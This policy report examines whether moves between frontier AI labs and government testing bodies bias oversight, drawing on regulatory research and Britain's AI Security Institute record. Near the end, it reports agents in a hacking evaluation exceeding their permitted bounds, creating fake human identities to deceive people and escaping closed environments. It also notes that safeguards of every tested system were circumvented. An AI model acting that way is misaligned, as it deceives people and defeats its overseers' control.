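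Some free-market critics make the opposite charge to the AI Now Institute's. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their sales. On this view, sincere campaigners lend legitimacy to strict rules that companies profit from. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe are both losing sight of the companies that lobby against regulation.

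Critics therefore have a stronger case about what an institute chooses to test than about how strictly it tests. Lab alumni who worry about catastrophe may well neglect other harms, and a similar concern lay behind the dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment to the US center. But there is little sign that this worry makes them lenient towards companies on catastrophic risks.

### Former staff as critics

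Working at a lab for years does not guarantee loyalty to it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. According to Huamani, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and both companies had already had prominent resignations over safety in recent years. Irving's criticism of the labs was milder, but he too said that the market pushed them to put speed before caution.

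One academic told Wei and colleagues a story that supports the same conclusion, although they report it as evidence of how widespread industry ties are. At an AI ethics conference, the academic asked a small circle of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

People who turn against an employer can still share its view of the world. Coxon warned of self-improving superintelligence, which is also what the labs expect to build. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and started another company to develop the same technology. Someone like Coxon might judge Anthropic's safeguards harshly and still give little thought to discrimination or working conditions. A grievance can also distort judgment as much as loyalty can, so he might judge the safeguards too harshly.

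Public critics are not a fair sample of lab alumni. People who leave quietly get little press coverage, and no one seems to have counted how many of them agree with their old employers. Someone who has publicly denounced a company probably can't go back, whereas most officials who come from the labs still can. When a government interviews a candidate from a lab, it would learn more by asking which of the company's tests she thinks are inadequate than by asking how she feels about the company.

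## Does the prospect of a job at an AI company change how officials behave?

Most people who test or regulate AI for a government could work for an AI company later, whether or not they have done so before. If they believe that how they treat companies will affect their chances of being hired, that prospect could influence their decisions even if they share none of the industry's views and no company ever mentions a job.

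In a simple model, an official chooses how strict to be, for instance how hard to press a company about a failed test. Her choice may raise or lower the chance that a frontier lab later offers her a job. The incentive is this change multiplied by the extra pay she would get:

*incentive = change in the chance of an offer × (lab pay − pay elsewhere) × years in the job*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab would pay an official $1 million a year and any other employer would pay her $250,000. Over three years, the lab job would pay $2.25 million more. If leniency raises her chance of a lab offer by 4 percentage points, say from 10 to 14 percent, it is worth $90,000 to her on average. Strictness would be worth the same if it raised her chance by the same amount. Doubling the pay gap would double the figure in either case. Higher lab salaries therefore strengthen the incentive,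 but they do not determine whether it favours leniency or strictness.

The prospect of a job gives an official a reason to favor a company only if her conduct in office affects her chance of an offer. A famous researcher may be almost certain of an offer whatever she does, so she gains nothing by going easy on a company. A policy official whom the labs barely know has a much smaller chance, but it may depend more on whom she impresses. Former lab employees therefore do not necessarily have a stronger incentive to favor companies than career civil servants do.

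However, a high chance of a lab job also helps the government recruit. In the example, a 30 percent chance of a lab job after government is worth an extra $675,000 on average, which makes a public salary easier to accept. A rule against such moves would remove this attraction along with the incentive.

The model also includes only financial incentives. AISI staff who took large pay cuts to join evidently care about other things, though they may feel differently after several years on a government salary. Some may want a lab job for the computing power or the colleagues, which would have the same effect as higher pay at the lab.

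### What might companies reward?

The usual suspicion is that companies reward leniency. An official who wants a job at a lab avoids making enemies there, so she accepts a weak explanation or leaves a harsh sentence out of a report. This doesn't require a deal, but someone at the company has to notice her leniency, and the staff who discuss her findings with her are well placed to do so.

Treating a company favourably is not always bad for the public. In *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995), the economist David Salant considered utilities, which build plants that last for decades. They may hold back from building if they fear that a regulator will later stop them from recovering the cost. Regulators who hope to work in the industry have a reason to treat such investments fairly, so companies may invest more and customers may benefit. Voluntary testing of AI models could work in a similar way.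 A company may share more about an unreleased model with officials whose careers depend on its trust, because a leak would damage those careers. But those officials would also damage their careers by publishing something that the public ought to know.

Companies may also reward skill, and officials may show it by being demanding. Another economist, Yeon-Koo Che, argued in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) that the prospect of an industry job can make regulators work harder to acquire expertise. Finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent, as the US center's staff did, is the kind of work that might impress an employer, and OpenAI publicly credited the team. Che also argued that the hope of colluding with a company may make an official investigate it harder, because she has to discover its secret before she can agree to keep quiet about it. Che concluded that, under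 some conditions, a government does better to tolerate a little collusion than to eliminate it.

However, an official can be strict about finding flaws without insisting on costly remedies. A company wants to know about a flaw it can fix in a day, and may well admire the person who found it. It has less reason to admire an official who advised ministers to delay a release by three months. The prospect of a job could therefore make the same official test more thoroughly but give milder advice. Judging her by the number of flaws she found would then overstate how strict she was.

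Officials might also gain from complex rules. Someone who helped to write detailed rules knows how to comply with them, and companies will pay for that knowledge whether the rules are strict or lax. That official would have a reason to prefer forty pages of reporting duties to a short rule with the same effect. This seems more likely at the European AI Office, or among people who draft laws, than at the British and American testing bodies, which cannot make binding rules. AISI has also made some of its inside knowledge public. It published Inspect, the software framework for its evaluations, which researchers worldwide now use, according to the AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Research Officer*.

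The labs also compete with one another for staff. An official who embarrasses OpenAI may not hurt her chances of a job at Anthropic, but if she supports a rule that burdens every lab equally, she has no rival lab to turn to. The temptation to be lenient should therefore be stronger when officials make general rules than when they report on one company's model.

### How large is the pay gap?

Government salaries are easier to establish than lab salaries. The AI Security Institute offered its next chief research officer £230,000 to £240,000 a year, plus an employer's pension contribution of £66,631 on the lower salary. The institute's *Director AISI* gave a range of £100,000 to £162,500 for a director who would lead its roughly 200 staff as an equal partner of the research chief. The director runs policy, national security and operations, while the research chief decides the scientific direction.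 The British government therefore pays more for the skills that labs also want.

Even so, raising public pay weakens the incentive only modestly. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lab would pay £1 million a year. For someone who would otherwise stay in government on £145,000, the most AISI pays below its senior leaders, a 4-percentage-point change in the chance of an offer is worth about £103,000 over three years. For someone on £235,000, it is worth about £92,000. A salary 62 percent higher therefore reduces the incentive by only about a tenth. To remove the incentive through salaries alone, a government would have to pay nearly as much as the labs.

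The government also asks the director to stay for three years and the research chief for one, though neither period is binding. The research chief probably has the best chance of a job at a frontier lab, and has to spend part of that shorter stay dealing directly with the labs and building trust with them. This is hard to avoid in a post of this kind.

The financial incentive depends heavily on which private employer might hire the official. In 2023, Axios reported that the US government could pay a federal chief AI officer, the executive who manages an agency's own use of AI, at most $212,100. The limit has risen a little since. The median package for a chief AI officer in the private sector was around $300,000, according to the jobs site Glassdoor. With that gap, a 4-percentage-point change in the chance of an offer is worth only about $10,500 over three years, compared with $90,000 in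 the frontier lab example, so an ordinary corporate job in AI would hardly tempt anyone to soften a report.

Shares make the gap harder to calculate because their value depends on how the company does after the official joins. An official who hopes to join later will gain mainly from growth after she arrives, so she has less reason to protect today's share price than an official who already holds shares.

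### Where federal chief AI officers went

Research on where officials in AI posts go next is scarce. In October 2026 the Washington think tank Brookings published *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former federal chief AI officers. The study found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. This is some evidence against the idea that a federal AI post is a stepping stone to an entirely different career in industry.

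The finding fits how agencies filled these posts. By May 2024, according to Axios (2024), the 24 largest agencies and dozens of smaller ones had chief AI officers, and the White House budget office allowed agencies to choose an existing executive. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, chose its chief financial officer. Someone who took on the AI title alongside a management job will naturally go on to another management job.

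Travis Hoppe's career is an example of such continuity, though he may not have been among the 27. He spent 15 years in federal service, starting with protein-folding research, and became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* gives his later position as chief AI officer at the company GroundVue, which is not a frontier lab.

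The study has little bearing on the oversight of frontier labs, because most chief AI officers had no part in that oversight. GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* quotes their official duties, which are to coordinate their agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage the risks of that use. They might favour a possible employer when advising on purchases, but they do not decide whether its next model is safe enough to release. Heavy buying would also be weak evidence of favouritism. Desouza (2026) describes the Trump administration as focused on speeding up federal agencies' adoption of AI, so an officer who signs many contracts may be following policy.

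A sample of 27 people is also too small to show much about moves to a handful of labs. For an officer who came from the technology industry, a job at an AI company could count as continuing their existing career. A study of where people went next also cannot show how they behaved before they left.

### Officials who joined AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group critical of the AI industry, made a wider count in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). By August 10, it had found more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The group checked work histories against professional biographies and government records.

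The group defines AI companies very broadly, including makers of AI hardware, lobbying groups, consulting firms with clients in the AI industry, and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. It does not say what share of senior Biden officials the 100 represent, or whether more officials went into AI than into law or finance. Political appointees also lost their posts when the administration ended in January 2025 and had to find other work. The group accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed out other officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI.

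*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) focuses mainly on the future. It lists former officials selected because they are likely to hold power again under a Democratic president, and it describes the revolving door as a tool that helps the industry get what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". But a company can use a former official's contacts and knowledge of government even if she was strict in office, so the list does not show that anyone weakened a rule in the hope of a job.

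The list could still affect officials now in government. Their incentive depends on what they believe about their own job prospects, and more than 100 examples suggest that these are good. But they can't tell from the list whether lenient predecessors did better than strict ones.

Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic is the most relevant to the oversight of labs, because she had run the US government body that tests their models. She had advised President Biden on economic policy, and an official told TIME that she worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning. In February 2024 she became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump took office. She later became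 head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile by the conference organiser Concordia.

It looks bad when the head of a testing body signs an agreement with a company and later works for it. But this agreement gave the government access to models that it had no legal power to demand, and OpenAI, which she did not join, signed one too. A change of president is also an ordinary reason for a director to leave. To show that the prospect of a job influenced her, a critic would need evidence that she accepted weaker terms from Anthropic than she could have got, or that the institute treated Anthropic's models more leniently than OpenAI's.

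Dean Ball had no authority over any lab. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 and announced on August 11 that he had left for a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, MeriTalk reported. Ball writes in *Biography* that his main task in those four months was drafting the administration's AI Action Plan. Almost 11 months later, on July 6, 2026, he was due to start at OpenAI as head of a new team, Strategic Futures, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. The team works on legislative proposals and on the company's own governance, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*.

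Ball's lack of power over individual companies does not rule out that the prospect of a job influenced his work, because a national plan can favour the labs as a group. But he had a public reputation that did not depend on his government post. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government who often writes about AI policy. OpenAI may have hired him mainly for his ideas and only partly for his time at the White House.

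Hiring Dean Ball did not guarantee OpenAI goodwill in Washington. Within two weeks of his start date, a senior Pentagon official attacked his views on regulation. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggests that this could complicate the company's relationship with the administration he had served in.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is an even weaker example of a regulator moving to industry. In August 2026 Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relationships with governments. Until July he had led a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. He had also been a justice of California's Supreme Court and worked in Barack Obama's White House, but both jobs ended before governments began testing frontier models.

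His closest public link to AI regulation was California's Frontier AI Working Group, which he co-led. The group advised the state and could not bind any company. Its 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more and that the law protect whistleblowers. These recommendations were hardly lenient, but Anthropic has also called for transparency rules, so they would not have hurt his chances there.

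A private post created a clearer conflict of interest. Cuéllar was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, from January 2026 until he stepped down to take the new job. A trustee who hopes for a senior position at the company has the same incentive as an official who hopes for one, but the rules for public officials do not cover the trust.

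Other officials dealt with AI mainly as customers. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would join it to advise on national security. As with the chief AI officers, the concern would be whether the hope of a job affected what his department bought.

### What would show that the prospect of a job mattered?

An official's later job at an AI company is weak evidence that the prospect of it changed her behavior in government, because companies choose whom to hire. Suppose a lab recruits an official who was always lenient with the industry. She may have been lenient because she wanted the job, or she may have sincerely thought the risks were small and been hired for that view, and her record would look the same in either case.

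Studying only the officials who leave for AI companies misses any who softened reports in the hope of an offer that never came. The incentive applies to everyone who would like a job at an AI lab, and many of them may still be in government.

Timing would help separate these explanations. If an official became more lenient after she started thinking about a job, compared with her own earlier decisions and with colleagues who handled similar cases, the prospect of the job would be a plausible cause. The evidence would be stronger if she became more lenient only towards the company that later hired her. Researchers would need to know when she first discussed a job, because she might not leave until many months later. They would also need her test plans and draft reports to see what she left out.

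The evidence would look different depending on what companies reward:

| What companies reward | What officials would do before leaving | Whom companies would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Soften findings or advice, above all about a likely employer | Officials who had treated them gently |
| Skill | Look for more, and more serious, flaws | Officials with strong technical records |
| Knowledge of complex rules | Write or defend more complicated rules than necessary | Officials who had drafted or applied those rules |

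None of these patterns would be conclusive. A tester who makes several important discoveries and then joins a lab may have been trying to impress it, or she may already have been that good. Companies may also reward different things in different jobs, such as skill in a researcher and friendliness in a policy adviser.

No government seems to have published the records needed to compare AI officials who later join AI companies with those who don't. There may also be too few decisions to compare. AISI has tested only dozens of models, and both the models and the tests keep changing, so a mild report could as easily reflect a safer model as a more lenient tester. Bank supervisors and patent examiners make thousands of fairly similar decisions, which gives researchers a much better chance of seeing whether those who later join the industry behave differently.

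## What do other regulated industries show?

Researchers have studied the revolving door among patent examiners, enforcement lawyers, bank supervisors and credit analysts. Some of these employees were lenient toward the firms that later hired them, and others had tougher records than their colleagues. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers often studied different relationships.

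### Leniency towards future employers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide which inventions deserve patents and many later join law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who left granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. The comparison accounts for examiners who are generous to everyone and firms whose applications are always good. The office also assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised unit, so examiners can't easily pick out a favourite firm's best ones.

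A patent examiner might still approve a firm's applications and later join it because she admires its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at other firms in the same ZIP code as her future employer, since people choose jobs partly by location. Grant rates for those firms were 6.2 to 11 percent higher too. Examiners were most lenient in years when firms were hiring heavily. Those who left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed did not.

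The favours seem to have lowered the quality of patents. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers were cited 21 to 27 percent less often by later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal. They also accept that the hope of a private job may have made examiners work harder, an effect their comparison could not measure.

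Credit analysts work for private rating agencies, but they too judge firms that may later hire them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

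*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes a 1986 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. Cohen found that commissioners who later worked in the industry had been less supportive of it than other commissioners, but that they voted more in its favour in their final year. An average over an official's whole time in office could therefore hide a late shift.

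### When employers reward toughness or skill

The best-known evidence of toughness comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

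SEC lawyers who left for law firms had much the same record as the others, except that they won larger damages where damages were involved. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than one at the median, was associated with 28 percent higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8 percent more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4 percent more likely. One explanation is that specialist firms wanted good litigators, and lawyers showed their ability by pursuing cases hard.

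Another explanation is that these lawyers were better to begin with. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability with measures such as education and experience, and argue that the distinction matters little for policy because the SEC got tougher results either way. But it matters to a government considering restrictions on such moves. If the hope of a job made lawyers work harder, a restriction would reduce the effort of those who stayed. If they were better from the start, the main loss would be fewer good applicants.

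There were also some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who joined specialist firms, those based in Washington were less likely to have had cases that led to criminal proceedings. The SEC collected lower damages when the defending firms employed many of its former lawyers. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) cites work by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who found that SEC attorneys filed more enforcement actions after they faced stricter limits on their later jobs.

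A bigger gap is that deHaan and colleagues could study only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. The SEC does not publish data on companies that it investigated and left alone, so the study would miss a lawyer who dropped a case as a favour. They tested for this only indirectly, by checking cases with heavy press coverage, where the SEC probably had less choice about filing charges. They found no sign of milder treatment in those cases. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

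Credit analysts provide better evidence on skill, because later events show whether their ratings were right. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2017) examined 24,406 ratings that 245 analysts at the agency Moody's gave to securitised debt (loans bundled for sale to investors) between 2000 and 2009. She measured each analyst's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings.

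Prestigious investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. Compared with the average for analysts covering similar products at the time, being one standard deviation more accurate was associated with a 78 percent (5.5 percentage point) higher chance of getting such a job. Optimistic ratings did not generally improve an analyst's chances. They did help with banks whose products the analyst had recently rated, though those banks still gave more weight to accuracy.

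Kempf also finds some evidence that the prospect of a job made analysts work harder. Analysts became more accurate after news that more banks, and so more possible employers, would enter the part of the market they covered. The improvement was concentrated among those most likely to change careers.

The evidence on bank supervisors covers how strictly agencies enforced the rules, rather than how strict individual supervisors were. Lucca and colleagues collected the CVs of about 34,000 current and former American banking regulators from a professional networking site. They estimated that when severe enforcement orders rose by one standard deviation, the share of people in the sample who entered regulation that year rose by about 1.7 percentage points, and the share who left rose by about 0.3. They reasoned that departures for the private sector would have fallen during strict enforcement if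 supervisors won jobs there through leniency.

Lucca and colleagues think people may join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. But the data do not show whether the people who left were the strict ones. Strict enforcement could also have led banks to hire more experts, whatever those experts had done in government. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve".

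### Why the findings differ

Kempf noticed that researchers tend to find strictness when they study how officials who move to industry treated firms in general, and leniency when they study how an official treated the firm that later hired her. The same examiner could be strict with most law firms and generous to the one she hopes to join.

The SEC study could not have detected this kind of favour, because none of the lawyers in it joined a law firm they had faced in a case. That is reassuring in itself, but it also means that the toughness deHaan and colleagues found was never towards a lawyer's own future employer.

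Broader research on former officials has the same limitation. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors report that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies came from government, but only 128 of them had moved within the same sector. Moves between sectors tell us little about regulators who join companies they used to inspect.

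Incentives also depend on what future employers can see. Other lawyers can watch an SEC lawyer handle a case, and anyone can compare a Moody's rating with its later correction. A patent examiner's skill is harder to judge because a wrongly granted patent may take years to cause problems. But a law firm knows immediately how an examiner treated its own applications, since the patent office's letters name both the examiner and the firm. An examiner can therefore probably impress a firm more easily by being generous with its applications than by judging them correctly.

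The number of possible employers affects whether accuracy or favours do more for someone's job prospects. Moody's analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired soon by a bank whose products they were not rating as by one whose products they were. A reputation for accuracy therefore helped most of them more than a favour to one bank. With only three banks, an analyst would probably have rated all of them, and favours would have been more tempting.

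### People who arrive from industry

Much less is known about people who move from industry into government, although this is the direction most in dispute. In a small test within the SEC study, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in toughness between lawyers who had come from private law firms and other lawyers. The test covered 195 lawyer-case pairings in which the lawyer's earlier career was known, and 141 of these involved a lawyer from a private firm.

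With so few cases, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The lawyers had also been paid to defend clients, which doesn't require believing in them, and lawyers are used to changing sides. An AI researcher who spent five years building a company's models may be more attached to those models than a lawyer is to a client.

Studies of the Federal Communications Commission reached different conclusions about the effect of an industry background. William Gormley found in 1979 that commissioners from industry were more favourable to broadcasters, but Cohen found in 1986 that this background did not affect their votes. Votes may also be the wrong measure. NewsLab, summarising a later study of the commission, notes that influence can also work through how officials frame an issue and which subjects they never raise. For example, an AI tester from industry might leave out a risk that her former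 colleagues thought far-fetched.

Duchin and Wang have the most striking evidence against the idea that industry experience makes regulators lenient. They traced the careers of roughly 500 people who headed 50 US agencies between 2000 and 2022. After accounting for differences between agencies and between years, they found that agencies issued 53 percent more enforcement actions a year under heads who worked in the private sector both before and after the post. These heads were also more likely to oversee complicated rules.

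However, this comparison can't isolate the effect of arriving from industry, because it doesn't count an agency head who came from a company and then retired as a revolving-door regulator. It also counts any private employer as the private sector, including law firms and consultancies, not only companies that the agency regulated. Arriving from the private sector and leaving for it are hard to separate in practice, because agency heads with earlier private-sector experience were more than twice as likely to work there afterwards. If lab alumni are similar, a government that hires them will often get people with a strong chance of going back.

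Crop approvals are a closer parallel to AI testing, because officials there judge particular companies' products. *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* (Katic, 2015) examines how quickly the US Department of Agriculture approved genetically modified seeds between 1995 and 2010. Katic concluded that companies got more favourable outcomes when people moved between them and the department, in either direction. Companies that later hired an official had an advantage only while the official was still at the department, which suggests that it came from the official's influence there and not from expertise the official brought to the company.

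Companies with worse regulatory records were more likely to have such ties, which makes it less likely that they did well simply because their products were better. However, a company with an unusually bad record may improve anyway. Fast approvals are also not necessarily wrong, since an official who knows a company's methods might understand its application sooner. In separate work on 17 federal commissions, Katic found support for the idea that regulators hire from industry partly to learn how to regulate well, and she suggests that this could offset some of the harm.

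Veltrop and de Haan's survey of Dutch financial supervisors bears more directly on shared identity, but it measured the supervisors' job performance, not their decisions in particular cases. Overall, the research on regulators hired from industry gives no reliable estimate of how much, or even in which direction, industry experience usually changes their decisions.

### What should carry over to AI

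AI testers differ from these officials in ways that affect which results should apply to them:

| Officials | What future employers can see | Do officials judge their likely employers? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Decisions on the firm's own applications | Often | Leniency towards future and possible employers |
| SEC trial lawyers | Work on court cases | Not in the cases studied | Toughness among those who joined specialist firms |
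| Moody's analysts | Public ratings and later corrections | Sometimes | Banks mainly rewarded accuracy, but some also rewarded optimism |
| AI testers in Britain and the United States | Detailed findings on the company's own models, and some published research | Usually, if they hope to join a frontier lab | No comparable study |

Leniency towards a specific prospective employer is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. There are only a few frontier labs, so someone who has tested models for several years has probably dealt with most of the labs that might hire her. Each lab sees how she treats it, but much of her work stays confidential. Her position is therefore closer to a patent examiner's than to an SEC lawyer's. The patent results also suggest that favours are more likely when the labs are hiring heavily.

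The size of the effect should not carry over to AI testing. Patent examiners have great discretion over individual decisions, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their supervisors' review as mostly a "rubber stamp". An AI tester who works in a team has colleagues who may object if she softens a result. On the other hand, patent examiners showed this leniency with a fairly small pay gap. At 2024 rates, examiners typically earn about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while patent attorneys can start at up to $160,000, and frontier labs can offer far more than that.

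The reward for skill that Kempf found should partly carry over to AI testers. A lab can easily recognise a tester who finds a serious flaw in its model, but it is harder to tell whether a tester who judged a model safe was right, because there may be no later correction. Testers therefore have more to gain from finding impressive flaws than from judging overall risk carefully.

The toughness of SEC lawyers is a poor guide to how staff at the British and American AI testing bodies will behave. These bodies cannot collect damages or bring charges, so the labs have little need to hire people who know how to defend against them. The finding may apply better to the European AI Office, which can fine companies and so could give them a reason to hire such people. Even there, officials might still do favours when choosing which companies to investigate, as testers might when choosing what to test.

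The link between bank enforcement and job moves should not carry over to the British and American AI testing bodies either, since they do little formal enforcement. But the same research found that supervisors with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. These bodies compete with much higher salaries, so they should expect at least as much difficulty keeping staff.

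None of these estimates is good enough to predict whether former AI lab researchers will be neutral, as the lack of a difference among SEC lawyers might suggest, or lenient, as faster crop approvals might. Of these studies of people who joined regulators from industry, only Katic's compares companies that had ties to a regulator with companies that did not, the comparison that matters most when a former OpenAI researcher tests models from both OpenAI and its rivals.

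## Has Britain's AI Security Institute been rigorous or lenient?

Nobody can yet compare how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its staff's former employers with how it treats other companies, because it has not published its full results by company. The public knows who runs it, some of its findings, and what happened in autumn 2026 when American companies stopped giving it new models.

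### Who works there and how they got the job

According to The Star, the institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the executives. The companies that the institute tests therefore helped persuade the government that it needed a testing body. That is an unusual start for an oversight body, but it doesn't mean the companies expected lenient treatment.

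The AI Security Institute's recent directors have come mainly from government. Adam Beaumont, named as interim director on its website in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, was director by September and shared the title with Nate Burnikell by late November. The website lists Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who led the original taskforce, as chair.

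Lab alumni have had more say over the science. Geoffrey Irving, who joined to do technical work close to policy, was chief scientist until he left in 2026. He worked alongside Chris Summerfield, the research director, who had led a team at Oxford. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, has been chief technology officer and advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI. On September 23 the government also made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If lab alumni bring their old employers' assumptions with them, it matters most in posts like these, whose holders help decide what is worth testing.

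No one seems to have counted what share of AISI's staff previously worked at frontier AI labs. AISI says only that its more than 100 technical staff bring experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", which would be true whether ten or eighty of them had worked at a frontier lab.

Some of them joined without an open competition. British departments normally have to fill civil service posts through one, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that it was competing with employers who normally took candidates from application to first day in a week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a new kind of exception called a class approval. The Commission approves a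 type of role and a way of recruiting for it, and the institute can then hire a limited number of people on those terms without open competition. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews.

The institute reports to the Commission on how it uses these approvals. After a small pilot, the Commission raised the number of exceptions allowed and extended the method to other organisations.

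Class approvals help AISI compete with the labs for staff. But without a public advertisement, which would oblige AISI to consider people its staff don't know, recruits are more likely to be acquaintances of existing staff. For former lab employees, many of those acquaintances will be at labs. The conditions the Commission describes concern the role and the quality of the interviews. It mentions no condition about candidates' ties to AI companies, although other civil service rules may cover these. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves only for senior posts (Pay Band 2 and above), so the published list cannot show how many ordinary researchers came from a lab. AISI also advertises many of its jobs openly.

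### What the institute has found

AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which draws on the annual report of the institute's parent department. In at least one case, described earlier, Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards in response.

The total number of vulnerabilities is less informative than it sounds. AISI has tested more than 30 models, so dozens of vulnerabilities could mean only one or two per model. The total also doesn't show how serious they were or how many the companies fixed before release. A tester could report every trivial flaw, withhold a grave one, and still have a high total.

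The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though on some newer models this took its experts much longer. The result is awkward for companies that advertise their safeguards, and lenient testers could easily have stressed only the improvement. Ministers were more inclined to stress the improvement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the government worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

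AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete on its own, based on how long a skilled person would need. It earlier estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then are improving even faster. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks nearly three times as long after a year, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long.

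In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found continued improvement on standard hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The government acted on the result within days by sending British business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) adds that Mythos was substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model the institute had previously tested. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the evaluation also drew interest from other governments, and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many wanted to learn from the institute's work.

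The Mythos evaluation is good evidence of the institute's skill but weaker evidence of its independence. A finding that a model is very good at hacking warns the public, but it also confirms that the company has built something powerful, which may help the company sell it. A finding that safeguards don't work has no such benefit for the company, so the institute's record on safeguards is a better test of whether it will displease one. But safeguards are also the part of its work that the institute can describe least openly.

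AISI has been fairly candid about its own failures. It published an incident report after AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations went beyond what the testers had allowed and created fake human identities to try to deceive people. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts this among three major cases of agents escaping the closed environments they were supposed to work in. In another, he writes, OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before disclosing it.

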